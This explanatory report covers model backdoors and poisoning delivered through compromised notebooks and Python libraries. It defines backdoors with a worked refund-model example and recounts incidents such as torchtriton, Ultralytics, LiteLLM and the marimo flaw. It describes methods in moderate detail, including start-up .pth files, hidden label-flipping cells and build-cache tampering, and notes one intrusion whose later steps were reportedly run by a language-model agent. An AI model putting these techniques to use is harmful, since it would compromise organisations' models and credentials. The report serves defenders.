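# Model poisoning and backdoors through compromised Jupyter notebooks and software libraries

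## Which outside code takes part in building a model, and what is a backdoor?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. A training program sets the weights by adjusting them step by step until the model's answers fit a collection of examples. Most people who build models write in Python, and many of them use notebooks, which are documents of text and runnable code cells that open in a browser. Jupyter is the usual notebook system. They rely on libraries, which are packages of code that other people wrote and published, for nearly everything else, from reading a spreadsheet to computing on a graphics card.

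An attacker who takes over a notebook, or slips malicious code into a library, can run a program where the model is built. Like other malicious software, that program can steal data and passwords. It can also plant a backdoor in the model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a feature the attacker has chosen.

### One project from start to finish

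In an invented example, an online shop wants a model that sorts refund requests into "pay" and "check by hand". An analyst opens a notebook in a browser, and a process called the kernel runs the code in its cells on a rented cloud machine. The kernel has the permissions of the machine and account it runs under. On a cloud machine, these often include a cloud role, an identity that the provider attaches to the machine. That role might give access to the storage where the shop keeps customer records. The first outside code in the project is the notebook software and any extensions. This code handles every cell the analyst types and every result that comes back.

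Next the analyst installs libraries, usually from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site that Python's installer uses by default. Installation alone can run a stranger's code. Some packages arrive ready-built, and the installer does little more than copy their files. Others arrive as source code with a build script, setup.py. Cisco Talos warns in *The serpents tongue luring the python out of its den* that this script runs automatically and can do anything its writer likes. Many analysts install into a virtual environment, which prevents version conflicts by keeping each project's libraries separate. It doesn't protect the analyst's files from a malicious package, because the package's code still runs under the analyst's account.

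The analyst asks for perhaps a dozen libraries and gets many more. Most libraries need other libraries, called dependencies, to work, and those have dependencies of their own, called transitive dependencies. *PyPitfall* (2025), a study of 378,573 PyPI packages, found an average of 2.6 direct and 129.6 transitive dependencies per package. The larger figure counts a library each time it appears in a package's dependency tree, so the number of distinct libraries per package is lower. The trees had nearly 48 million entries in total but only 57,767 different packages, so some libraries are dependencies of a very large number of projects.

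Machine-learning packages can have unusually many dependencies. In *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025) counted 305 direct and transitive dependencies for transformers, Hugging Face's language-model library. They counted 14 for requests, a widely used Python library for fetching web pages. These counts include libraries that only the package's own developers need, so an analyst who installs transformers gets fewer than 305. In a wider comparison, several machine-learning packages had more than 150 dependencies, while none of the packages maintained by 50 popular Linux projects did.

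A project's own list of dependencies, if it has one, gives an incomplete picture of the outside code it uses. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the code of 52 open-source language-model projects in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*. Only 30 had a file listing their dependencies, with 11.9 entries on average, whereas the average project's code used about 39 packages. Part of that gap exists because the 39 include modules that come with Python, which nobody would list. But searching a project's own code does not reveal transitive dependencies, so the true number is higher than 39. Together, the 52 projects used 388 packages from outside Python's standard library. Of all the packages, including standard ones, 60.1% appeared in only one project, and the rarer packages were mostly third-party.

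Once the libraries are installed, the analyst's first cell imports them, and importing a package also runs its code. *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code*, in the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, points out that a malicious release does nothing by this route if nobody imports it. Most installed packages are eventually imported, however. The handbook's example is two malicious releases of the training library lightning in April 2026, which started the attacker's program in the background while the import finished normally.

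Next, the notebook reads three years of refund requests. Data libraries open the files, clean up the text and split the requests into one set for training and one for testing. A tokenizer, another piece of library code, turns words into numbers. All of this code has access to the customers' full messages. It can also change a message or its label before it reaches the model, without changing the stored file.

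Training often starts from a model that someone else has trained and shared on a public site such as Hugging Face. Some shared models need their own Python code, and Gao and colleagues note that a setting named trust_remote_code makes the loading library fetch and run it. Developers often turn this setting on permanently in their code. The training library then repeatedly takes a batch of requests, collects the model's answers, computes the loss (a number for how wrong the answers were) and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Code that runs during this process can change the examples, the labels, the loss and the weights.

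Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, observed that the operator of a typical training pipeline did not write much of its code. Dozens of contributors frequently updated the open-source parts, and other modules came from commercial vendors. They looked at three code collections widely used at the time, fairseq, transformers and fast.ai, and found that the tests checked only the shape of the loss, meaning the dimensions of the array that holds it, so a wrong value in an array of the right shape would have passed.

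Once training ends, a library writes the model to a file, often in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file can run code when somebody opens it. The analyst then places the model in a model registry, the store from which the shop takes models into production. The registry usually holds each model as a bundle of weights, settings, and wrapper code that prepares each input and returns the answer. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who alters the wrapper and metadata but leaves the weights alone. This changes the model's behaviour, but comparing the weights with the originals shows no difference.

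Finally, the shop's server loads the bundle into a runtime, the software that runs a finished model. Outside packages can also extend the runtime. ONNX Runtime and PyTorch, the two examples in *(A)iSpy* (2026), accept extensions that rearrange the model's computations for speed, add new operations or connect the model to particular hardware. Because such an extension works on live requests, it can read what customers write and alter the model's answers.

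### Why one bad library is enough

The refund project may load a hundred libraries by the time it trains. One of them might only draw a progress bar, but Python does not limit that library's access to what it needs for that task.

All the packages that a Python program imports run in the same process and share its memory. Gao and colleagues explain that importing a package, even a transitive dependency the analyst has never heard of, lets it read and change the program's global variables and functions. Calling one of the package's functions also exposes the calling function's local variables, including ones it never passed on. In a harmless demonstration, an unrelated package changed PyTorch's value of pi to 3.0, and the rest of the program then used that value. A progress-bar library therefore has the same access to the program's memory as PyTorch or the analyst's own code. This access matters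 more in a notebook because the kernel often stays alive for hours, with the customer data, the half-trained model and perhaps passwords in memory.

This is hard to fix from within Python. *Python Security*, an online guide, advises against building a sandbox (a closed compartment for untrusted code) inside CPython, the standard version of the language, because there are too many ways out. It recommends running all of CPython inside a sandbox instead. That can keep a bad library away from other files and machines, but not from the training data and the model, which have to be inside the sandbox for the work to happen. Gao and colleagues argue that having the program check its own libraries for tampering as it runs doesn't help much either, since a malicious dependency could overwrite the check as well. They consider a separate monitoring process possible but too complicated.

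An attacker with access still has to make the backdoor work. The writer of a malicious library does not know which projects will install it, what data they hold or what kind of model they train, so the code has to handle these differences without the writer's help.

### What a backdoor is

Researchers have treated backdoors as a supply-chain problem since *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Gu and colleagues trained a road-sign model that mistook more than 90% of stop signs for speed-limit signs when a small sticker was present, and a digit-reading model whose error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They also found a model in the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular source of ready-trained models, whose published hash (a fingerprint of the file) did not match the file on offer. None of the model's 24 user comments mentioned the mismatch.

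For an exact definition it is convenient to use the notation of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov. Let θ be a normally trained model and θ* a backdoored one. An ordinary input is x, and its correct answer is y. A function μ adds the trigger to an input, so that x* = μ(x), and a function ν fixes the answer that the attacker wants, y* = ν(x, y). In the simplest attacks ν returns the same answer every time. The model θ* has a backdoor if it performs two tasks:

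- the main task m: θ*(x) = y when the input has no trigger;
- the backdoor task m*: θ*(x*) = y* when it has one.

The attacker's answer has to be one that the model can already give, which in the refund project means "pay" or "check by hand". The attacker doesn't always have to add the trigger to an input. The trigger can be something that already occurs in ordinary inputs, such as a certain name in a review, so that anyone who writes that name sets off the backdoor. This kind of trigger has to be rare, because the two tasks have different correct answers for the same inputs, and a common trigger would lower the model's ordinary accuracy.

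Definitions of a backdoor differ slightly. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) requires that, without the trigger, the backdoored model give the same answer as the clean model, including its mistakes, rather than the correct answer. Taken literally, both versions describe an ideal, since no real model is right on every input. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) requires only that the model give the attacker's answer with high probability on triggered inputs, and that its performance on the clean task stay close to that of an unpoisoned model.

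Backdoor experiments therefore report two numbers. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For a model that writes software, *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) measures attack success as the proportion of targeted prompts that the model completes with the attacker's code.

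Suppose now that an attacker has planted a backdoor in the refund model. The trigger is the phrase "greetings from Ostend", and the attacker's answer is "pay". Before training, the shop set aside 10,000 old requests as a test, and none of them contains the phrase. The attacker, for his part, takes 500 dubious requests that ought to go to a human, adds the phrase to each and counts how many the model pays. With invented but plausible numbers:

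| Test | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 old requests, sorted correctly | 9,600 (96.0%) | 9,590 (95.9%) |
| 500 dubious requests with the phrase, sorted as "pay" | 20 (4%) | 490 (98%) |

The shop sees only the top row, where a difference of a tenth of a percentage point is no cause for alarm because two training runs without a backdoor can differ by as much on the same data. Testing more old requests would not help, because they would not contain the phrase either. Even if two of the 10,000 did contain it by chance, they could change the accuracy by no more than 0.02 points. To measure the bottom row, the shop would have to know the phrase. The table includes the clean model's 4% because a model sometimes pays a dubious request by mistake even without a backdoor, so an attack success rate means little unless we know how often a clean model gives the same answer.

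### Three different things called poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker changes the data a model learns from. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as control over a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. In the refund project, an attacker would add a few hundred old requests containing "greetings from Ostend", all labeled "pay". The shop's software works as intended. If the shop finds the bad records, it can delete them and retrain the model.

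In what Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call code poisoning, the stored data stays clean and the training software creates the backdoor, for instance by generating examples that contain the trigger while it runs. An audit of the 10,000 test requests, or of all three years of records, would find nothing wrong, and retraining with the same library would restore the backdoor. NIST covers this case under "source code control", which includes changes to third-party libraries, and notes that attackers can mount backdoors this way, particularly when a customer outsources training.

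Unlike a model with a learned backdoor, a malicious model file runs the attacker's program when somebody loads it. The model inside may sort refund requests correctly with or without the phrase. The program harms the machine and whatever the machine can reach, and retraining the model does not undo this because the program has already run. Writers use the same terms for both attacks. *Models Are Codes* (2024) has "malicious code poisoning attacks" in its subtitle, and its references include a headline by the security firm JFrog about model files with a "silent backdoor". Security firms typically use "backdoor" to mean a hidden way into a computer, and their reports of poisoned models often concern malicious files. Machine-learning papers usually mean a model that has learned something it should not have, from bad data or through bad code. A security firm's count of "backdoored models" and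 a machine-learning paper's attack success rate may therefore measure unrelated things.

NIST's term "model poisoning" does not clearly separate changed weights from a malicious file. NIST uses it for attacks in which the adversary controls the model and its parameters, which would cover changing the weights after training. But its examples also include supply-chain attacks in which a supplier adds malicious code to the model, which is close to the case of a malicious file.

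## How do attackers get into cloud notebooks?

An attacker must get into the analyst's notebook before changing the refund model through it. Getting in takes no knowledge of machine learning, and most intruders that security firms have described were looking for free computing power or passwords.

### What a Jupyter server does

When the analyst runs a cell, the browser sends its text to the Jupyter server, a program on the rented cloud machine. The server passes the text to the kernel to run, then returns the output to the browser. The server also opens and saves files, and it usually offers a terminal, a window for typing commands directly to the operating system.

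A Jupyter server normally requires a password or a token, which is a long random string that the server generates when it starts. Anyone who has the token can connect. By default, the server also accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so strangers cannot reach it until somebody changes the configuration.

Jupyter is designed to run whatever code the user types, so anyone who gets past the token can run programs on the machine with the permissions of the account that runs the server, without exploiting any flaw. On most websites, an intruder who logs in with someone else's password can do only what the site's developers allowed, and needs a further flaw to take over the machine.

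An intruder can also use the machine's cloud role, without a password, to reach any storage the role can access. HiddenLayer's *Supply Chain Threats* (2023) includes a demonstration on Amazon SageMaker, a cloud service for building models, in which a tampered model stole training data from a badly configured storage bucket. HiddenLayer noted that a malicious package could have done the same.

### Servers left open to the internet

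Some Jupyter servers are reachable from the internet and have no token or password. Attackers can find them through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Most of what we know about these attacks comes from honeypots, decoy machines that security firms leave open to record what intruders do.

Aqua Security's *Threat Alert* describes an attack on a honeypot, a decoy server left unprotected to attract attackers. *JupyterLab Web-based Notebooks* (The Hacker News, March 2022) covered the report. Aqua described the attack as the first Python ransomware aimed at Jupyter notebooks. The attacker entered through the unprotected server, downloaded encryption tools, pasted in a Python script by hand and ran it. The script encrypts every file under a chosen path, then deletes itself. No ransom note appeared, and Aqua assumed that either the attacker was experimenting or the honeypot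 had timed out before the attack was complete.

Aqua searched Shodan at that time and found about 200 Jupyter servers without authentication, some of which were probably also honeypots. Aqua researcher Assaf Morag told SecurityWeek that more than 11,000 Jupyter servers were reachable from the internet. The 200 open ones were under 2% of these, but Morag added that many passwords on the rest would be easy to guess. In another search, Aqua found 10,000 visible notebooks, 70 of them open.

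These counts are too old to show how many servers are open in 2026. A more recent scan, Bitsight's *Project Jupyter Jupyterlab Global Footprint*, lists 24 observations of JupyterLab servers with flaws that the project fixed in 2026. That is a small sample, and it measures outdated software, which can still be protected by a good password.

The next well-documented campaign dates from October 2023. Cado Security's *Qubitstrike* describes an attacker who connected to the firm's Jupyter honeypot from an address in Tunis, opened the terminal and typed a few commands over 195 seconds. One fetched a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner and killed any miners left by earlier intruders. The script also hid the new miner with a rootkit, software that conceals other programs from the machine's owner. It then searched the disk for credential files, including those for Amazon Web Services (AWS)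 and Google Cloud, and sent their contents to the attacker over Telegram. Cado had planted fake AWS keys on the machine, and soon after the theft somebody tried to use them. Dark Reading's *Jupyter Notebook Ripe for Cloud Credential Theft, Researchers Warn* (2023) called the attacker a Tunisian hacker, although Cado said the addresses might belong to a proxy.

Mining attacks continued in 2025. That March, *Exposed Jupyter Notebooks Targeted to Deliver Cryptominer* (Gould, 2025) described one that worked on both Windows and Linux and could mine nine cryptocurrencies. Cado Security also found a version of the attack for PHP websites on one of the attackers' servers. The attackers apparently had no special interest in machine learning and treated Jupyter as just another kind of exposed system.

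None of these reports describes an attempt to alter a model, but a honeypot is a poor place to look for one because it has no model headed for production. Someone who wanted to corrupt a particular company's model would also have little reason to pick a random open server from Shodan.

### The marimo flaw of April 2026

A password protects a server only if the server checks it for every type of connection. marimo, a newer notebook system that competes with Jupyter, verified the user on every live connection between browser and server except the one for the terminal. Anyone who could reach the server could therefore open a terminal with a single connection.

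marimo's developers published a security advisory on the flaw, now catalogued as CVE-2026-39987, at 21:50 UTC on 8 April 2026. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) reports the first attack on its honeypots at 07:31 the next morning, 9 hours and 41 minutes later. Nobody had published a working exploit by then. The attacker ran a nine-second test, came back to look around by hand, and on a third visit took a file of fake credentials, including AWS keys. Sysdig put the credential theft at under three minutes.

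The 9 hours and 41 minutes may overstate how long marimo's users had to react. Sysdig set up these honeypots only after the advisory came out, so it could have missed earlier attacks elsewhere. But 125 other addresses scanned the honeypots in the first 12 hours without using the flaw, so this was not yet a mass attack. Sysdig took the speed as a sign that attackers use AI to turn advisories into exploits. The evidence for that is weak in this case, since the advisory named the unprotected connection and the exploit consisted of connecting to it, which a competent person could have managed in an evening.

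More attackers arrived within days. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-39987 update*, counted 662 exploit events from 11 or 12 addresses (Clark gives both figures) between 11 and 14 April. The intruders most often looked for passwords and keys in the machine's environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. One installed remote-control malware from a page on Hugging Face. Clark pointed out that tools for scanning models would not have caught the malware, because the page held no model.

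According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-39987*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added this flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. It did so on 23 April, two weeks after the first attack that Sysdig saw. Some servers remained unpatched. On 10 May an intruder entered through a marimo notebook and copied an internal database within about an hour. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) attributes the steps after the break-in to an agent run by a language model.

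marimo is smaller than the mainstream notebook systems, but Sysdig warns that any internet-facing program with a critical advisory is a target, however popular it is. A team that picks an unusual notebook system is therefore not safe just because few others use it.

### Notebook files from strangers

An analyst can let an attacker in by running a malicious notebook, even if the server has a strong token and no known flaws. People who build models often start from a notebook that someone else wrote, such as a tutorial or the code for a published paper. If the analyst chooses "run all", a malicious cell in a long notebook runs along with the rest and has the same access as the analyst's own code.

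A notebook file contains the results of its last run as well as its code, and those results can include web content such as formatted tables and buttons. JupyterLab, the main Jupyter interface, removes dangerous elements from saved results before displaying them, so opening a notebook should be safe. Debian's *CVE-2026-42557* describes how this protection failed in JupyterLab versions before 4.5.7. An attacker could save a notebook with a fake button linked to one of JupyterLab's own commands. JupyterLab responded to clicks anywhere on the page without checking whether the button was part of its own interface, so a single click could run the attacker's code even if the user had not run any cell.

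Project Jupyter's *Security releases* announced the fix along with two others. One closed a similar hole, through which a click could give an attacker the user's authentication token. The other concerned extensions, the add-ons that change how JupyterLab works. An administrator can restrict users to a list of approved extensions, but as GitLab's *CVE-2026-42266* (2026) explains, JupyterLab did not enforce the list correctly. This flaw matters mostly where the administrator has disabled kernels and terminals or moved them to another machine, because on an ordinary server a user who can run a cell can install packages anyway.

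Another JupyterLab flaw followed in August 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-73417* (2026) classifies it as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in a web page the user trusts.

HOL's *Command linker attributes in HTML enable one-click command execution from untrusted content* (2026) lists the one-click flaw with a severity score of 9.6 out of 10 but does not mark it as exploited. Concern about hostile notebook files therefore rests on what they could do, whereas attacks using the marimo flaw have been recorded. Hostile files would also be harder for a honeypot to catch, because it has no analyst who downloads notebooks and clicks on their contents.

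### A start-up script attached with stolen keys

An attacker with the right cloud credentials can bypass the notebook's login. Whoever controls the cloud account also controls the machine that runs the notebook, including what the machine does when it starts.

SageMaker lets customers attach a script, called a lifecycle configuration, that runs when a notebook machine starts. Customers normally use it to install libraries or change settings. The security researcher Or Azarzar showed that an attacker could use AWS's web interface to attach a malicious script instead. When the machine starts, the script opens a connection to the attacker, who can then send commands back over it. *Becoming the trainer*, by Brett Hawkins, presents a tool that automates Azarzar's method for security tests. Hawkins works at IBM's X-Force Red, a team that companies hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses.

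In Hawkins's scenario, an organisation has left AWS keys in a public GitHub account. The attacker uses them to list the organisation's notebook machines, stops one, attaches the script and starts the machine again. The script runs as root, the account with full control of the machine. The attack works even if the notebook has a password and is not open to the internet.

The stolen keys must have full administrative access to SageMaker. A notebook can still be useful to an attacker who has such keys, because its own cloud role may give access to storage that the keys do not. Hawkins also notes that notebook machines often hold further credentials in their environment variables and scripts.

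AWS's logs record the whole sequence, in which a single user lists the notebook machines, creates a lifecycle configuration, then stops a machine, updates it and starts it again. Hawkins supplies a search for this pattern. An administrator who adds a start-up script for an ordinary reason could leave the same entries, so someone still has to check whether the change was intended. Hawkins says he and his colleagues have used these attacks in tests for clients, which is good evidence that the method works in real companies but not that criminals use it.

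### Flaws in the provider's own service

Cloud notebook customers also depend on the provider to isolate them from one another. Two flaws in Azure Cosmos DB, a Microsoft database service with built-in Jupyter notebooks, show how that isolation can fail.

In August 2021 researchers at the security firm Wiz disclosed ChaosDB, a flaw in Microsoft's cloud notebooks. They began in a notebook in their own account, escaped its restrictions and obtained the keys to other customers' databases. Microsoft turned the notebook feature off within 48 hours of Wiz's report. In 2022 Orca Security found another flaw, CosMiss, in the same notebooks. The service did not check who was connecting to a notebook, so anyone who knew the notebook's workspace identifier could read it, change it and run code in it.

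CosMiss was harder to exploit because an attacker would first have had to obtain the identifier, a long random string. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days and reported no sign that attackers had used either it or ChaosDB. Still, a strong password and carefully checked notebooks would not have protected a customer against ChaosDB, and the customer would probably have had no way to notice it.

### Why intrusions are hard to notice

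Security staff may not know that a notebook exists. Sysdig warns that research teams often set up notebook systems outside the normal security review and give them broad cloud credentials. According to OffSecML, a wiki about attacks on machine-learning systems, several users often share one host and can read or change each other's notebooks unnoticed. If the refund analyst shares a machine with five colleagues, an intruder who gets into one colleague's notebook may be able to edit the analyst's too.

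Notebooks also tend to contain passwords. An analyst may paste a database password into a cell to fetch data quickly and forget about it, and every copy of the file then contains the password. In one of Hawkins's scenarios, the attacker finds the login for a model-tracking server in plain text in a notebook. An intruder who uses that login appears in the server's records as the analyst.

It can be hard even to tell what code ran. Users can run the cells of a Jupyter notebook in any order, and the kernel keeps the results after they edit or delete a cell. Suppose an intruder adds a cell to the refund notebook that changes 300 labels from "check by hand" to "pay", runs it and deletes it. The changed labels stay in the kernel's memory, and the analyst trains on them. The saved notebook shows only the analyst's own code, and the stored records are still correct. Jupyter numbers each run, so the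 deleted cell would leave a gap in the numbers, but analysts often leave such gaps themselves when they try things out. marimo's design addresses this problem. SecurityWeek's *Critical Marimo Flaw Exploited Hours After Public Disclosure* describes it as a notebook that keeps code, outputs and program state consistent. That makes the notebook a better record of the analysis, but it did not stop intruders who came in through the terminal.

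Software developers often review each other's changes before release. Notebook changes frequently go unreviewed because people regard notebooks as experiments, even when the resulting model goes into production. Notebooks are also awkward to review. The file mixes code with charts, tables and run numbers, so rerunning it can produce pages of differences in which one altered line of code is easy to miss.

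Finally, the machine may be gone by the time anyone investigates. Teams often rent a machine for one training run and delete it afterwards, along with any logs they have not copied elsewhere. Intruders also destroy evidence. The ransomware that Aqua found deletes its own script, and Qubitstrike can erase system logs. Hawkins recommends automatically shutting down idle machines and deleting unneeded ones to give attackers less time. But deleting a machine also removes the evidence of what an attacker did to the model, unless the logs are stored elsewhere first.

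## How does malicious code get into the libraries that ML teams install?

Malicious code in a popular library reaches everyone who installs the bad version, without the attacker having to find them, while breaking into a notebook gives the attacker only one machine. Even with a strong token and a fully patched notebook server, the refund analyst could start the attacker's program by installing a routine update.

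### Routes into a package

Anyone can publish a package on PyPI under an unused name. People create about 700 to 800 new projects there every day, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), and most of the malware on the site arrives as new packages. The attacker then has to get people to install a package they have no reason to want.

One trick is to give a malicious package a name that is one typing error away from a popular library's, or that just sounds plausible, and wait for someone to install it. OffSeq's *nebulallm (PyPI) · Malicious Code* (2026) lists an example from October 2026, a package whose code ran during installation.

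Language models that write code can also lead analysts to install malware, because they sometimes recommend libraries that don't exist but have plausible names. If a model suggests the same invented name to many people, an attacker can register that name and publish malware under it. An analyst who copies the suggestion then installs the attacker's package, as does a coding agent that installs libraries by itself. A filter that compares new names with popular ones may miss the package, because an invented name need not resemble any real one. None of the attacks described below is known to have begun this way.

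Attackers can use a similar trick with the names of private libraries. Suppose the shop keeps its own library, refund-tools, on an internal server, and the analyst's installer looks both there and on PyPI. An attacker who learns the name can publish a malicious package under the same name on PyPI, and the installer may choose that one. Security researchers call this dependency confusion.

An attacker can reach far more people by compromising a library they already use. Many projects upload their releases with a publishing token, a long string that PyPI accepts in place of a password. Anyone who steals the token can upload a malicious release without touching the project's public source code. Sometimes an attacker can take over the whole account. Bernat recounts in *Defense in Depth* that in 2022 attackers registered the expired email domain of the maintainer of ctx, a package that had not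 changed since 2014. They then published a version that stole AWS credentials, which was downloaded about 2,000 times a day for about ten days. PyPI now checks for expired domains.

Attackers can also target the build system. Larger projects usually build releases with a service such as GitHub Actions, which runs a script, called a workflow, to test, package and upload the code. Some workflows start automatically when an outsider proposes a change, and a badly written one will run part of the proposal with access to the project's secrets. In April 2026, attackers exploited a workflow flaw in elementary-data, a tool for monitoring machine-learning systems. They obtained signing keys and account tokens and published a malicious version, 0.23.3, which was available for about twelve hours, according to Techzine's *Malicious Python package poses new supply chain threat* (2026).

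One theft can lead to another because, as PyPI points out, malware in a popular package collects tokens from the developers who install it, some of whom maintain popular packages themselves.

### When a package's code runs

In the refund project, a stranger's code could run when the analyst installed a package from source or imported a library. Code can also run whenever Python starts, which attackers exploited repeatedly in 2026. At each start, Python reads the .pth files in site-packages, the folder where the installer puts libraries. These files normally tell Python where else to look for libraries, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with the word "import". A package that installs a .pth file can therefore run its code every time Python starts, even if no program ever uses the package.

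Code in a build script runs once, on the machine that builds the package, but a start-up file runs every time Python starts in that environment, including when the analyst opens a new notebook kernel or starts a training job.

Removing the malicious package with pip, Python's installer, runs the malware again, because pip is itself a Python program. After a later attack of this kind, developers told users to delete the malicious files without starting Python, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Python запускал шпиона без вызова библиотеки. LiteLLM заразили прямо перед релизом*.

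Each virtual environment has its own site-packages folder, so a start-up file in one environment does not run in another. But once the malware is running, it can read the files of the analyst's other projects.

### torchtriton, December 2022

PyTorch, the most widely used library for training neural networks, publishes a stable version every few months and an experimental "nightly" build every day. In 2022 the nightly build for Linux needed a package called torchtriton. The PyTorch team kept this package on its own package index, and nobody had registered the name on PyPI.

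An attacker uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the name torchtriton, which was also the name of a package on PyTorch's own index. Pip gave PyPI precedence over PyTorch's index, so people who installed the PyTorch nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package. The attacker did not need a stolen password or access to PyTorch's systems.

The package contained a malicious program that ran when somebody imported its library, triton. PyTorch did not import triton by default, so some people who installed the package never ran the program. Where it ran, it collected the user name, the environment variables and the list of user accounts. It also copied up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, along with the user's SSH keys, which are used to log in to other machines. It skipped files of 99,999 bytes or more, so it would have missed most training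 data but not a typical password file.

The program sent all this out disguised as DNS queries, the requests that computers make to look up internet addresses. Firewalls usually let these through because most networked software needs them.

PyTorch learned of the package at about 4:40 p.m. GMT on 30 December, after roughly five days of exposure over the Christmas holidays. It removed the affected nightly builds, renamed the dependency to pytorch-triton and registered that name on PyPI with a dummy package so that nobody could repeat the attack. The stable version was not affected. According to Wiz (2022), the person behind the package said they had meant no harm and had deleted the data. Outsiders could not verify either claim, so users whose SSH keys had been taken would have been unwise to rely on them.

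### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics publishes a popular library for models that find objects in images. Between 4 and 7 December 2024, attackers released four malicious versions of it (8.3.41, 8.3.42, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46) in two rounds, using a different method each time.

In the first round, the attackers compromised the Ultralytics project's GitHub Actions workflow. Schneier, in *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*, notes that they exploited a known type of flaw that somebody had already reported. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces the malicious code to the workflow's cache, which keeps files from earlier runs to save time. The attackers tampered with the cache, and the next build packed their code into the release.

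Ultralytics used Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts uploads from a named workflow and gives it a short-lived credential each time. The workflow also attached an attestation, a signed statement of how, where and from what source it had built the release. The attestations on the first malicious releases were valid and accurate, because Ultralytics' own workflow had built the files from the company's repository, but the build also included malware from the cache.

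In the second round, the attackers used an old PyPI publishing token that the workflow could still access. The project probably no longer needed the token after moving to Trusted Publishing, but nobody had revoked it. These releases had no attestation, and the source repository showed no matching activity.

Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 were almost certainly the releases with attestations, and 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 the ones without. PyPI's analysis does not specify which versions belonged to each round, but 8.3.41 came out on 4 December and the version numbers rise with time. PyPI's staff could consult the upload records and the public log of signatures, so its account is more reliable here than a published summary of an article by Thoemmes, which states that the first two releases bypassed GitHub Actions altogether.

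The payload was XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the malicious packages were available for more than 12 hours. The payload probably shortened that period, because mining uses a lot of processor time and users began to complain about busy machines. According to the summary of Thoemmes's article, the first detection came from Google Colab, a hosted notebook service whose automatic abuse checks flagged the activity within hours. A program that only copied a password file would have been much harder for Colab to detect.

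### A near miss at PyTorch

PyTorch's build system had a similar weakness a year earlier. Security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan found it before any known attacker did. They reported it to Meta, PyTorch's original developer, in August 2023 and published their account in January 2024.

PyTorch ran some of its workflows on machines that the project maintained itself. GitHub's default setting required a maintainer to approve a workflow run only if the person proposing the change had never contributed before. Researchers fixed a typo in the project and became contributors once a maintainer accepted the fix. The workflow in their next proposed change ran on one of PyTorch's machines without anyone's approval.

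The project did not wipe these machines between jobs, so the researchers could stay on one and collect credentials from later builds. Those credentials would have let them tamper with PyTorch's published releases. They stopped there and reported what they found. The torchtriton attack reached only users of the nightly build, but this one could have compromised the stable version that most teams install.

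### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program send requests to many companies' language models through one interface, so a machine that runs it is likely to hold access keys for several AI services. The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a tool that developers use to scan their software for known security flaws.

A criminal group known as TeamPCP stole an access token from the Trivy project by exploiting a badly configured workflow. On 19 March, about three weeks later, it used the token to replace the code behind 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's GitHub Action, the component that runs the Trivy scanner inside other projects' workflows. Projects that specified one of those labels then received the attackers' code (Akamai, 2026). According to Datadog Security Labs, the group then compromised npm packages (npm is the JavaScript equivalent of PyPI), the internal GitHub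 of Trivy's developer Aqua Security, and the security firm Checkmarx, in that order.

LiteLLM scanned its code with Trivy before each release. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) names three weaknesses in that process. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, so it picked up a compromised one. All the build steps shared one environment. The tokens for publishing to PyPI and elsewhere were stored in that environment as permanent passwords. Trivy could therefore read the publishing tokens, although it needed to read only the code.

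The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They bypassed the project's build system, and the malicious code never appeared in its public repository. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) locates the payload of 1.82.7 in the file for the proxy server, one of the library's components, so it ran only when a program imported that file. Version 1.82.8 added a start-up file, litellm_init.pth, which ran the malware whenever Python started. PyPI's report describes the malware as running on installation. That is imprecise, but it makes little practical difference for 1.82.8 because the next Python command would have triggered the malware.

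FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the malware then gathered SSH keys, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, command histories and the credential files for AWS, Google Cloud and Azure. It also queried the internal address from which a cloud machine gets the credentials for its own role. It encrypted the data and sent it to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's but belonged to the attackers.

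On machines in a Kubernetes cluster, the malware also tried to spread to the rest of the cluster. Kubernetes is a system that runs an organisation's programs across a group of machines and gives those programs credentials for accessing the cluster. The malware looked for one of these credentials and used it to read all the cluster's stored secrets. It then tried to start a program with full privileges on every machine in the cluster, to leave the attackers a way back in. If the refund analyst's notebook ran on a cluster with broad permissions, one malicious package could have reached the machines of every other team using that cluster.

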